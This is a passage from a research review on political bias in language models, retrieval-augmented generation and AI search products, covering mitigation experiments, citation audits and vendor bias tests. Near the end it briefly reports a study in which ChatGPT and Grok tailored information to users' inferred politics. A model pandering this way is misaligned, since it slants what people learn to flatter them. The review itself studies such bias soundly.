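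Newer and larger models did no better on PoliFrameQA. Eight Llama and Qwen models released between 2023 and 2025 answered 500 of the questions, and their density stayed between 0.079 and 0.120. Density rose from 0.079 in Llama 2 7B to 0.118 in Llama 3.1 8B, although the newer model's answers were about half as long. It was almost the same in Llama 3.1 70B, at 0.120. In Qwen 2.5, it fell from 0.115 in the 7B model to 0.090 in the 72B model. But in both families, the larger model reproduced a greater share of each side's biased facts, by 3.1 to 12.5 points. Some of these increases are within the margin of error, which is five to six points for each share. The test included no current frontier models.

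### Adding prompts and preference training

Lai and colleagues then combined each of four methods with the same balanced sources. One prompt defined left, centre and right reporting and told the model to balance its coverage. Another asked only for neutrality. For DPO, they built pairs of answers and marked as preferred the one that reproduced less of each side's biased material. For reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they trained a reward model on the same pairs and added a penalty for moving too far from the original model. They tried RLHF only on Llama 2 7B because of the resources it requires. The last three columns of the table give the share of each side's biased facts that the answers reproduced.

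| Model and method | Coverage | Density | Left | Right | Centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, no method | 0.447 | 0.079 | 0.512 | 0.579 | 0.517 |
| Definitions prompt | 0.437 | 0.070 | 0.590 | 0.552 | 0.526 |
| Neutrality prompt | 0.437 | 0.067 | 0.589 | 0.586 | 0.553 |
| RLHF | 0.404 | 0.064 | 0.577 | 0.623 | 0.667 |
| DPO | 0.228 | 0.026 | 0.574 | 0.609 | 0.627 |
| Qwen2 7B, no method | 0.540 | 0.100 | 0.598 | 0.596 | 0.610 |
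| Definitions prompt | 0.448 | 0.071 | 0.578 | 0.576 | 0.564 |
| Neutrality prompt | 0.428 | 0.067 | 0.620 | 0.572 | 0.555 |
| DPO | 0.206 | 0.024 | 0.635 | 0.655 | 0.692 |

Every method lowered both density and coverage. DPO lowered both by far the most, cutting density by about two-thirds in Llama and three-quarters in Qwen, and coverage by roughly half or more. The researchers call this a "say less, say neutral" failure, in which density falls mainly because the answers contain far fewer facts.

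That explanation does not fit the numbers. Density is a proportion, so shortening an answer does not lower it unless the cuts fall more heavily on biased facts. If an answer with 20 facts, two of them biased, loses half of each kind, its density is still 0.1. If it loses ten neutral facts instead, its density rises to 0.2. Removing mostly biased facts would lower the density, but it would also lower the share reproduced. Under DPO that share rose for every side in both models, although the training pairs had rewarded the opposite.

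With the same number of biased facts, density could fall only if answers contained more facts in total. Qwen's original answers averaged 21.8 facts, so a density of 0.1 means about two biased facts per answer. For two biased facts to give a density of 0.024, an answer would need about 90 facts, or nearly 400 words at Qwen's usual rate. The researchers capped answers at 256 tokens, roughly 200 words, so longer answers cannot explain the result either, unless the DPO models ran under a different limit.

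The appendices do not resolve the question. The appendix on answer length covers only models without any added method. Another describes DPO as shrinking coverage and density "by an order of magnitude", but they fall by only between a half and three-quarters.

Averaging may explain part of the discrepancy. The share reproduced gives equal weight to each combination of question and side, so it would barely change if a model dropped biased facts mainly where there were many of them, but this effect is probably too small to explain a fall of this size. The measures may also have covered different sets of answers, for example if empty answers counted as zero for coverage and density but were left out of the shares. Until someone reports the number of facts in the DPO answers, the fall in density is poor evidence that DPO reduced slant.

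The loss of coverage in PoliFrameQA is easier to interpret. It suggests that when DPO made summaries of congressional debates more neutral, it may also have made them omit much of the content. The two experiments used different models and training pairs, so the result is a reason to measure coverage but does not settle whether DPO generally reduces it.

The prompts reduced bias less but had smaller drawbacks. Only the definitions prompt on Qwen lowered the share of biased facts from all three sides, by two to five points, and it also lowered coverage by about nine points. Telling a model to be balanced evidently does little to help it recognise which true facts make a text slanted.

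### Articles about disputed COVID-19 treatments

Two studies varied retrieval, prompts and sampling temperature using documents about a scientific controversy. Salari, Nunes Delfino and colleagues (2026) collected 1,117 academic articles on COVID-19 from 2020 to 2022 for *Uncovering Ideological Bias in RAG with Lexical Multidimensional Analysis*. Most followed accepted medical standards, but some promoted treatments that health regulators had not approved, such as hydroxychloroquine with the antibiotic azithromycin. The follow-up, *How Temperature Shapes Ideological Discourse in Retrieval-Augmented Generation?* (Salari, Amamou and colleagues, 2026), uses the same corpus, although the counts in its table add up to 1,107 articles, of which 116 promote disputed treatments.

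The researchers looked for pairs of words that tended to occur in the same articles, then sorted them using factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of correlated variables. A linguist interpreted the groups as three dimensions, each with two opposite "discourses". For example, one discourse endorses hydroxychloroquine, and its opposite examines the pandemic's effect on mental health. The five most typical articles for each discourse, 30 in all, were used as the retrieval documents.

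At least one of the six discourses, labelled "research ethics", is not an ideology in the usual sense. It is based on word pairs such as "translation" with "omissions" and "content" with "reliance", which look like fragments of a publisher's standard disclaimer.

In the first study, GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen 2.5 7B answered 36 questions five times each. With retrieval on, they received the three closest passages from the discourse assigned to that question. Some prompts also described the discourse, listed its typical vocabulary and told the model to reflect it. The researchers then measured how similar the answers were to the discourse's reference texts, using embeddings for meaning and word frequencies for vocabulary. Averaging their embedding scores over all models and discourses gives this table, where 1 is the highest possible similarity:

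| Prompt | No documents | With documents |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| Describes the discourse | 0.73 | 0.84 |

Retrieval brought the answers closer to the reference texts under both prompts. Describing the discourse in the prompt increased similarity slightly when documents were retrieved but reduced it otherwise. Salari and colleagues conclude that models adopt the ideology of the documents they retrieve, and that a description strengthens this effect mainly when combined with retrieval. The paper's text and its table of significance tests are inconsistent about which differences are significant, but all four p-values for the effect of retrieval are below 0.05.

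Similarity is a poor measure of whether a model has adopted a position, because a model's summary of an article will share its subject and vocabulary even if it contradicts the article's claims. In one of the paper's examples, Gemini answered an ordinary question about hydroxychloroquine and azithromycin, without documents, by saying that rigorous trials had found no significant benefit. When the prompt described the discourse, still without documents, Gemini wrote that the combination "has shown promise". The description reversed the medical advice, yet Gemini's average similarity without documents fell under that prompt for all three discourses that favour disputed drugs.

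The prompts differed in other ways too. The ordinary retrieval prompt told the model to use only the supplied passages, while the prompt with a description also let it use its own knowledge. No condition supplied passages from the opposite discourse, although doing so would have helped separate the effect of an article's position from that of its subject.

The follow-up repeated the test at temperatures of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. Temperature had a statistically significant but very small effect on similarity. When the prompt included documents and a description of the discourse, the average embedding score rose from 0.826 at a temperature of 0.1 to 0.835 at 0.5, then stayed almost level. At 0.5, adding the documents to a prompt that already had the description raised the score by about 0.10. Adjusting the temperature would therefore do little to limit the influence of slanted documents.

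Salari and colleagues also report that, with the ordinary prompt and no documents, similarity rises sharply at a temperature of 0.3 and then falls back. This is probably a data error, because at 0.3 the scores without documents for GPT-4o-mini, GPT-3.5 and Qwen are almost identical to their scores with documents. Qwen's score for the discourse endorsing hydroxychloroquine, for example, jumps from 0.801 at 0.1 to 0.901 at 0.3, then drops to 0.815 at 0.5. Gemini's scores without documents stay distinct from its scores with documents and show no such rise.

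A further prompt, tested on GPT-4o-mini, described the discourse and told the model to stay neutral and not to reflect it. Similarity fell at every temperature, most in vocabulary and least in meaning. The model may have avoided the listed words while still making many of the same claims. This approach also requires the operator to know in advance which ideology the documents contain.

### How training changes the response to documents

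None of these experiments compared, before and after training, how much a model's answers shift when the political slant of the retrieved documents changes. Training could increase or decrease this sensitivity, and researchers have found both effects in non-political tests.

General training for chat can weaken a model's use of supplied text. *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024) found that few examples in three common training sets depended on material supplied earlier in the conversation, which fits its hypothesis that models learn to give the user's text less weight. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) describes a related effect in which fine-tuning a model on answers it already knows increases its reliance on memory. Its remedy is to train the model on passages that contradict what it knows, so that it has to follow the passage to answer correctly.

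DPO can have the same effect if the preference pairs reward it. In *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026), DPO made a model more likely to follow a document that conflicted with its memory. The researchers had already found a direction in the original model's activations that governed whether it followed the document or its memory. Adding that direction to the original model as a steering vector, without DPO, recovered 35% of DPO's gain within the paper's limits on side effects. Steering could therefore change how readily a model follows documents, as well as its political lean.

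Training can also unintentionally change how sensitive a model is to features of the documents it is given. *Emergence of Context Characteristics Sensitivity in Large Language Models* (2026) tracked how models responded to features such as a document's length and word overlap with the question. Supervised fine-tuning produced the same sensitivities in all four models. DPO then weakened or strengthened them, depending largely on whether the preferred and rejected answers in its training data differed on those features. In Llama 3.1 8B, DPO strengthened the response to word overlap. A developer who builds preference pairs to reduce political slant could also unintentionally change how the model uses documents.

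The closest political evidence comes from Liu and colleagues, who found that retrained models with equally neutral scores can differ greatly in how much a source's endorsement shifts their answers.

### What the linear relation implies for combined methods

The linear relation between retrieval bias and system bias lets an operator predict the effect of combining a biased retriever with a retrained model. The prediction below is derived from that equation using illustrative numbers and is not an experimental finding.

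Write the relation as

R_b = s × E_b + a

where a is the intercept. Take a model with s = 0.6 and a = −0.24, close to the approximate values for Llama 3.1 8B. A retrieval bias of +0.4 gives 0.6 × 0.4 − 0.24 = 0, so the operator tilts the retriever to +0.4. The developer then retrains the model, and the operator leaves the retriever alone.

| Effect of retraining | s | a | Score with retrieval bias still at +0.4 | Retrieval bias now needed |
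|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | −0.24 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Removes the intercept | 0.6 | 0 | +0.24 | 0 |
| Lowers sensitivity | 0.2 | −0.24 | −0.16 | 1.20 (impossible) |
| Raises sensitivity | 0.9 | −0.24 | +0.12 | 0.27 |
| Halves both | 0.3 | −0.12 | 0 | 0.40 |

If training moves the intercept to zero, the old retriever pushes the answers to +0.24, so two corrections that each work alone overcorrect when combined. The system then leans right by as much as it would have leaned left with balanced documents before the retraining.

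If training instead lowers the sensitivity to 0.2, no choice of documents can bring the score to zero. Even if the retriever fetched only conservative documents, the score would be −0.04. The difference from zero would be too small to detect with a 200-question test, but the operator would have to remove every liberal source to reach that score.

The last row is the exception. With the retriever set to −a/s for the old model, the score after retraining is

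R_b′ = a′ − a × (s′/s)

where a′ and s′ are the new values. This is zero only if training changes the intercept and the sensitivity in the same proportion. Nothing in the training methods described so far aims at that, so it would be a coincidence.

The table treats sensitivity and intercept as independent, but they may not be. The weighted-average version of the relation, which fitted the results of Kim and colleagues better, sets the intercept at (1 − s) times the prior lean. An intercept of −0.24 and a sensitivity of 0.6 then imply a prior lean of −0.6. If training lowers s to 0.2 without changing that lean, the intercept becomes −0.48 and the score with the old retriever is −0.40 rather than −0.16. In this version, giving less weight to the documents gives more weight to the prior lean, so a loss of sensitivity would increase bias more than the table indicates.

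With several documents, retraining could move the score away from zero even if the total sensitivity stayed the same. For example, three documents might have weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, with an intercept of −0.21, and the retriever might bring the score to zero by tilting only the document in first position, to 0.525. If retraining reversed the weights to 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, the same tilt would contribute only about 0.05 and the score would be about −0.16.

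The same calculation should account for prompts and sampling settings. Kim and colleagues expect sensitivity to vary with the prompt and the task, and they suggest rewording the prompt to raise it in models that barely respond to documents, but they left testing to future work. A new system prompt could therefore undo a carefully chosen retrieval bias even if the model's weights stay the same.

Temperature can also change the score, at least when a model samples its answer to a forced-choice question. A model that picks the liberal option 90% of the time at a temperature of 1 would pick it 75% of the time at a temperature of 2. Its score would improve from −0.8 to −0.5 only because its answers were more random, and it would still rank the two options in the same order.

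No published experiment appears to have tested this derivation by retraining a model and remeasuring both its intercept and its sensitivity with political documents. *Retrieval Improvements Do Not Guarantee Better Answers* (2026) has a similar structure. It trains a retriever and applies DPO to the model that writes the answers, but its questions are about AI policy documents, and it measures answer quality rather than slant.

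Some evidence suggests that the settings also work on new questions if the model stays the same. Zhao and colleagues used their fitted equation to choose combinations of documents with a predicted score of zero, then tested them on a different set of political questions. The measured scores all stayed within the range set by ordinary retrieval, although the researchers warn that a different mix of questions could weaken the correction. They also advise estimating the weights separately for each model, which means estimating them again after a model is retrained.

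An operator who combines methods should therefore test the whole system and retune the retriever after every change to the model or its prompt. Two runs are enough to fit the line, one with only liberal documents and one with only conservative ones. If the scores are −0.84 and +0.36, half their difference gives the sensitivity, 0.60, and half their sum gives the intercept, −0.24. A third run with mixed documents would show whether the relation is still roughly linear. Training the model before tuning the retriever avoids having to tune the retriever twice.

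## Audits of deployed chatbots and AI search

Outside researchers cannot test the parts of a commercial chatbot separately. When a user asks about a Senate race, the model may write its own search queries, choose pages from the results and draw on earlier conversations, all under a system prompt that the researchers may never have seen. An audit therefore records what the finished product does. Audits from 2025 and 2026 show that chatbots differ widely in the sources they use and that some of those sources are partisan. They provide much less evidence on whether searching the web makes the answers more or less slanted.

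### Which of two articles a model cites

Dai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Media Source Matters More Than Content*, isolated one step of AI search, the choice of which article to cite. They took news from 2024 on AllSides, because most of the models' training data ended before then. Each of the 1,340 questions had two articles on the same event, one from a left-leaning outlet and one from a right-leaning outlet. GPT-4o wrote the questions so that either article could answer them. Three annotators checked 50 of the pairs and judged the two articles equally relevant in 94% of them.

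Each model received the question and two passages of about 90 words, each with its title and the name of its outlet. The prompt told it to write a short answer and cite only the most relevant passage. The researchers ran every pair in both orders and calculated a citation preference index:

index = 100 × (left citations − right citations) / (left citations + right citations)

A positive index means more citations of left-leaning outlets, which is the reverse of the bias score's sign convention. GPT-4o's index of 9.2 means about 55% of its citations were to left-leaning outlets and 45% to right-leaning ones. The paper describes Qwen 2.5 14B, with an index of 10.6, as 10.64% more likely to cite left-leaning sources, but a split of 55.3% to 44.7% means it cited them about 24% more often than right-leaning ones.

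The researchers then removed the outlet names in one run and swapped them in another, so that the left-leaning article carried the right-leaning outlet's name. In a separate test, the models were given only an article's text or only its outlet's name and had to say whether the article leaned left or right, so guessing would be right half the time.

| Model | Index, real names | Index, no names | Index, swapped names | Leaning identified from text | Leaning identified from name |
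|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 6.8 | 2.1 | −0.7 | 58% | 98% |
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 5.1 | 2.7 | 64% | 99.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.7 | 1.4 | −4.7 | 59% | 96% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5.0 | 1.2 | −2.8 | 54% | 81% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 10.6 | 4.1 | −3.3 | 57% | 93% |

All five models favoured left-leaning outlets. If the name and the text have separate effects that add together, half the difference between the first and third columns estimates the effect of the name, and half their sum estimates the effect of the text. For Llama, the name contributes about 5.7 points and the text about 1.0. The name also matters more than the text for GPT-4o mini and both Qwen models. GPT-4o does not fit the paper's title, since its text effect (5.9) is larger than its name effect (3.2). Dai and colleagues report which side the models cited but do not rank individual outlets, so a few famous newspapers could account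 for much of the preference.

The models recognise a political leaning better from an outlet's name than from an article's text, partly because of how the test is designed. The correct labels are based on ratings of outlets, so a model that has memorised those ratings can answer from the name alone. Many of the articles also have little slant to detect. In one pair, CNN Business and Fox Business both reported that the American economy had added 216,000 jobs and that unemployment was 3.7%. Accuracy fell when the models were given the text as well as the name, to 95% for GPT-4o and 61% for Qwen 7B.

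The wording of the question affected the citations more than the outlet names did. Qwen 14B's index rose to 28.5 when GPT-4o wrote the questions from the left-leaning article alone, and fell to −21.5 when it wrote them from the right-leaning article alone. Some of that shift is due to relevance, because a question written from one article fits that article better. In a real product, though, users also ask loaded questions, and the model often writes the search query itself.

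Six ordinary search methods, given the same articles with their real outlet names, had indices between −2.8 and 1.6. The left preference therefore appeared mainly when a language model chose the articles. Even if a quota balances the documents before the model reads them, for example with two articles from each side, the model can still cite one side more often because of the outlet names. If the model also decides which pages to open, the operator has no separate retrieval step at which to apply a quota.

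Dai and colleagues found that simple remedies did not work well. When they told the models to keep their citations unbiased, or to analyse each article's political bias before answering, the preference for left-leaning outlets grew in nearly all cases. Removing the outlets' names reduced the preference, but the researchers advise against this because names also help a model tell reputable journalism from unreliable pages. They also warn that a publisher could exploit the preference by publishing right-leaning articles under a left-leaning outlet's name.

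### What AI search engines cite

A test that gives a model only two articles to choose from cannot show where the model would look on its own. Miyazaki and Thompson (2026), in *Inside AI's election news diet*, asked five models the same open question about each of the 35 American Senate races, every day for the 18 days before the November 2026 midterms. They recorded more than 15,750 answers, along with the models' searches and citations.

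The differences between the models began with their search queries. Claude searched for polls in 30% of its answers and for the candidates' positions in only 6%, while GPT and Gemini concentrated on positions and rarely searched for polls. About a quarter of GPT's citations were to government websites and almost a fifth to the candidates' campaign sites, while more than half of Claude's were to news. Most pairs of models shared fewer than 10% of their sources, even when they answered the same question on the same day.

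Each model also cited a different news outlet most often: AP for GPT, Yahoo for Claude, PBS for Gemini and the *New York Times* for Grok. Grok's result is a reason not to infer a chatbot's politics from its citations. Grok 4.3 leaned Republican in Phan and colleagues' test of policy preferences, yet conservatives often accuse the *New York Times* of a liberal slant.

Audits that record the political leaning of sources have found leanings in different directions. *Auditing LLM Editorial Bias in News Media Exposure* (2025) found that GPT-4o mini emphasised more right-leaning sources, Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly amplified them, and Gemini 2.0 Flash tilted modestly to the left. GPT-4o mini was also among the models that favoured left-leaning outlets in the paired articles. Both results can be true, because a model can prefer the article from the left-leaning outlet in a balanced pair and still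 have a more right-leaning source list than a conventional news aggregator, especially if the aggregator's own selection leans left.

The same model could also draw on a different political mix of sources if its developer switched search engines. *Social and Political Framing in Search Engine Results* (2025) found that Bing and DuckDuckGo returned significantly more right-leaning sources than Google. Right-leaning queries brought up more partisan material than neutral ones, while left-leaning queries did not differ significantly from neutral ones.

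A source's left-right rating also matters less if readers do not know who runs it. NewsGuard, a company that sells reliability ratings for news sites, put election questions to seven chatbots and collected 168 answers. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that 48.2% of the answers cited at least one partisan site that presents itself as local news, and only one answer identified such a site as partisan. NewsGuard has a commercial interest in the problem, but the finding fits what Peters and colleagues saw in Polistemics, where models faithfully reported the content of clear passages. A chatbot that treats a campaign network's article as local news may pass on its slant even if the chatbot has no political lean of its own.

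Broader audits are harder to use because they count several faults together. NewsTimes' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) describes a study by Forum AI that put more than 3,100 news questions to four chatbots. On elections, the answers failed on "accuracy, bias, or source selection" 90% of the time. Nearly 36% contained a factual error, and these errors account for a large part of the failures, so the 90% figure is a poor measure of how often a chatbot slants an answer. Among the biased answers, those from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini leaned left, and Grok's mostly leaned right. That direction matches many laboratory findings.

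### The companies' own tests

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five versions: neutral, mildly liberal, mildly conservative, and emotionally charged from either side. In the neutral version on immigration, the user asks what role the border plays in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy. In the charged conservative version, the user declares that the country is being invaded and asks why the military isn't involved.

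GPT-5 thinking, one of the tested models, graded the answers from 0 (no bias) to 1. It looked for five faults:

- dismissing the user's political viewpoint
- amplifying the political stance in the user's question
- giving a political opinion as the model's own
- covering one side more fully when the user had not asked for that
- refusing a political question without a good reason

OpenAI found little bias in answers to neutral and mildly slanted questions and moderate bias in answers to charged ones. Charged liberal questions produced more biased answers than charged conservative ones. The two GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than their predecessors, whose worst scores were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o. The scale doesn't measure the direction of bias, so a score of 0.1 could reflect a slant to the left, to the right or toward the user's own side.

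OpenAI also applied the grader to real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all responses showed signs of political bias. This figure is less reassuring than it looks because most people are not asking about politics. If one response in a hundred concerned politics (an invented share), an overall rate of 0.01% would mean that about 1% of political responses were biased.

The test did not cover web search, which OpenAI says involves separate systems for retrieving and selecting sources. The results therefore do not measure the slant of answers that ChatGPT builds from web pages.

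Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) tested models with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, in nine types of task that include persuasive essays, stories, jokes and analysis of evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether the two answers in each pair matched in detail, engagement and strength of evidence. It also recorded how often a model acknowledged opposing views and how often it refused.

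| Model | Even-handedness | System prompt in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | No |
| Grok 4 | 96% | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | Yes |
| GPT-5 | 89% | No |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | Yes |

Anthropic acknowledges that the comparison is uneven, because two of the models ran without a system prompt and system prompts can noticeably change the scores. Llama's low score also depends partly on the grader. In Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 regraded a sample of 250 prompts, and its grades differed most from the original grades on Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user asked.

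Part of Claude's score may come from what Anthropic calls character training. Since early 2024, the company has used reinforcement learning to reward answers that fit written traits. These include answering so that nobody could identify the model as conservative or liberal, and respecting traditional values and institutions alongside more progressive viewpoints. Anthropic publishes no comparison with and without this training, so its effect on the score is unknown.

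Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 repeats the test on these newer models, which share the same weights but have different safeguards. Without a system prompt, Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3%, compared with 94.9% for Mythos 5, and refusals fell from 5.1% to 2.1%. The gain came from humorous stories that argue a political position and from requests to persuade the user. With scores this close to 100%, the test can barely distinguish new models. Phan and colleagues' rhetoric test can still distinguish them because commercial models score far lower on it.

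The 2025 post and the even-handedness section of the system card both specify the system prompts, and the post also gives the reasoning settings. Neither mentions web search, so readers cannot tell whether Claude could look anything up. The scores are evidence of how the models write, but not of which sources they retrieve.

American procurement rules give companies a reason to publish such tests. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* explains that a 2025 executive order sought to limit federal purchases to language models that are "truth-seeking" and show "ideological neutrality". Brookings objects that the order defines ideological bias broadly enough to include concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. The order directed the White House budget office to let vendors demonstrate compliance by disclosing system prompts, specifications or evaluations.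 In October 2025, Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* noted that it was still unclear how companies could comply. The budget office's guidance that December asked agencies to obtain documents such as acceptable-use policies and model or system cards. A vendor could supply these documents without having tested its search feature for political slant.

### How people rate the answers

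People often see a political slant where the companies' tests find very little. Stanford's business school reports that when Andrew Hall and two coauthors asked users to judge answers from popular models, the users overwhelmingly perceived a left-leaning slant. A small change to the prompt made many of the models sound more neutral, and more users trusted the result. Hall suggests that companies could measure these perceptions and adjust their models accordingly.

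Much of the gap comes from what each method measures. Human raters judge how a single answer reads, while Anthropic's grader compares the help a model gives with two opposing requests. A model could pass the paired test by writing equally good essays for and against gun control, but still sound liberal when someone asks its opinion on the issue. Someone who reads only a critique of capitalism can't tell whether the same model would have hedged a critique of socialism.

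Automated graders are also more consistent than people. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on 92% of even-handedness judgements, whereas human graders in a similar exercise agreed on 85%. This consistency does not show that the models are accurate, because they may share a political lean. Human perceptions are not a reliable test of accuracy either, since some readers may see an accurate summary of climate science as partisan.

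Answer length can also change an audit's result. In June 2026, the *Washington Post* tested chatbots with questions modelled on earlier work by researchers at Dartmouth and Stanford. The chatbots had to answer in 30 words with personalization off, according to *AI politically biased*, Jewish World Review's reprint of the *Post*'s article. That leaves room for perhaps one short argument on each side. Business Today's *Are AI chatbots politically biased?* (2026) reports that ChatGPT frequently gave left-leaning arguments, while Gemini overwhelmingly gave both sides. Gemini's answers show that balance is possible within the limit, but a chatbot that covers both sides in 300 words might cover only one in 30.

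### Switching one feature on and off

For *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy studied how ChatGPT's answers vary with its memory feature, which carries information from a user's earlier conversations into new ones. In the last four days before the midterms, 160 users in five states with competitive Senate races asked election questions through their own accounts. Each user sent every question twice with memory on and twice with it off. ChatGPT rarely gives the same answer twice, so the researchers needed the repeats to measure how much answers differ under identical settings.

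Two AI judges from different companies rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side) without knowing whether memory was on. An answer with memory differed from one without it by 0.12 standard deviations (about 0.1 points on the scale) more than two answers without memory differed from each other. With memory on, answers moved 0.10 standard deviations toward the user's side. The judges found an outright voting recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. Sources and tone barely changed, so the slant seems to have come from what the answers emphasised.

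These effects are preliminary and very small, far smaller than the shifts Törnberg and Schimmel produced by having the asker claim to be a conservative Republican, although that experiment used survey questions instead of open ones. An average over 160 people may hide larger shifts for users who often discuss politics with ChatGPT. Long conversations may matter more than stored memories. In *AI Pandering* (2026), language models played users with different politics in extended conversations with ChatGPT and Grok about immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety. The simulated users never stated their ideology, but both chatbots adapted their information to the politics they inferred.

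No published audit appears to have tested web search the way CITP tested memory. Damião, Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models*, audited four search engines and two language models before the 2024 European and American elections, but comparing different systems does not show how search affects any one chatbot's answers. The laboratory results suggest that search should matter a great deal, since documents shifted most of the models tested. Researchers have not yet measured whether search moves the answers of current products toward the centre, away from it, or in different directions on different topics.

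Such an audit would need to check that the chatbot had searched. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI chatbots can search the web so why don’t they* reports that chatbots are inconsistent about when they use search tools. Two days after an American attack on Caracas, ChatGPT searched the web and correctly answered a prompt it had failed when *Wired* used it earlier, which suggests that it failed because it hadn't searched. If search moves an answer's bias score by 0.4 but the chatbot searches for only half the questions, comparing the two settings would show an average shift of 0.2, and the auditor would underestimate the documents' effect by half.

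### Tracing a slant to its cause

In *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, Miyazaki and Hall (2026) had five models from three companies, with web search, advise 36,300 invented voters in Japan's 2026 general election. Changing a voter's policy positions moved the recommendations by 50 to 98 percentage points, while changing demographic details moved them by 0.5 to 7. All five models converged on the Japanese Communist Party for left-leaning voters. This agreement across competing companies suggests a shared cause, which could be the pages that a search returns, similar training text, or a common tendency to match voters to the party with the most explicit platform.

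Recording each step of a chatbot's search helps locate the source of a slant. If the queries are neutral but the results lean to one side, the search engine or the web itself is the likelier cause. If the results are balanced but the citations are not, the model's selection of sources is the likelier cause. Miyazaki and Thompson recorded searches and citations, which makes this kind of diagnosis possible. A slant in the wording can still come from training, the system prompt or stored memories, and only the developer can change each of these separately in the finished product. Testing the model through a developer interface does not solve this problem because, as CITP points out, the consumer products add their own instructions, tools and personalization.

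An audit also describes a product only as it was on the dates of testing. The developer can replace the model, rewrite the system prompt or change search suppliers the following week, and the web pages change every day. Repeated testing can show when the answers changed, though not why. MIT CSAIL's *Peering inside political AI* queried 12 models almost daily from July to November 2024, using more than 12,000 prompts and collecting over 16 million responses.

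The test can change too. Anthropic warns in its system card that its scores for older models differ from those in earlier cards because it routinely updates its evaluations. An apparent improvement from last year's published score to this year's could therefore come partly from changes to the test. A sound comparison uses the same version of the test for the old and new models, which outsiders can do only while the developer still offers the old model.
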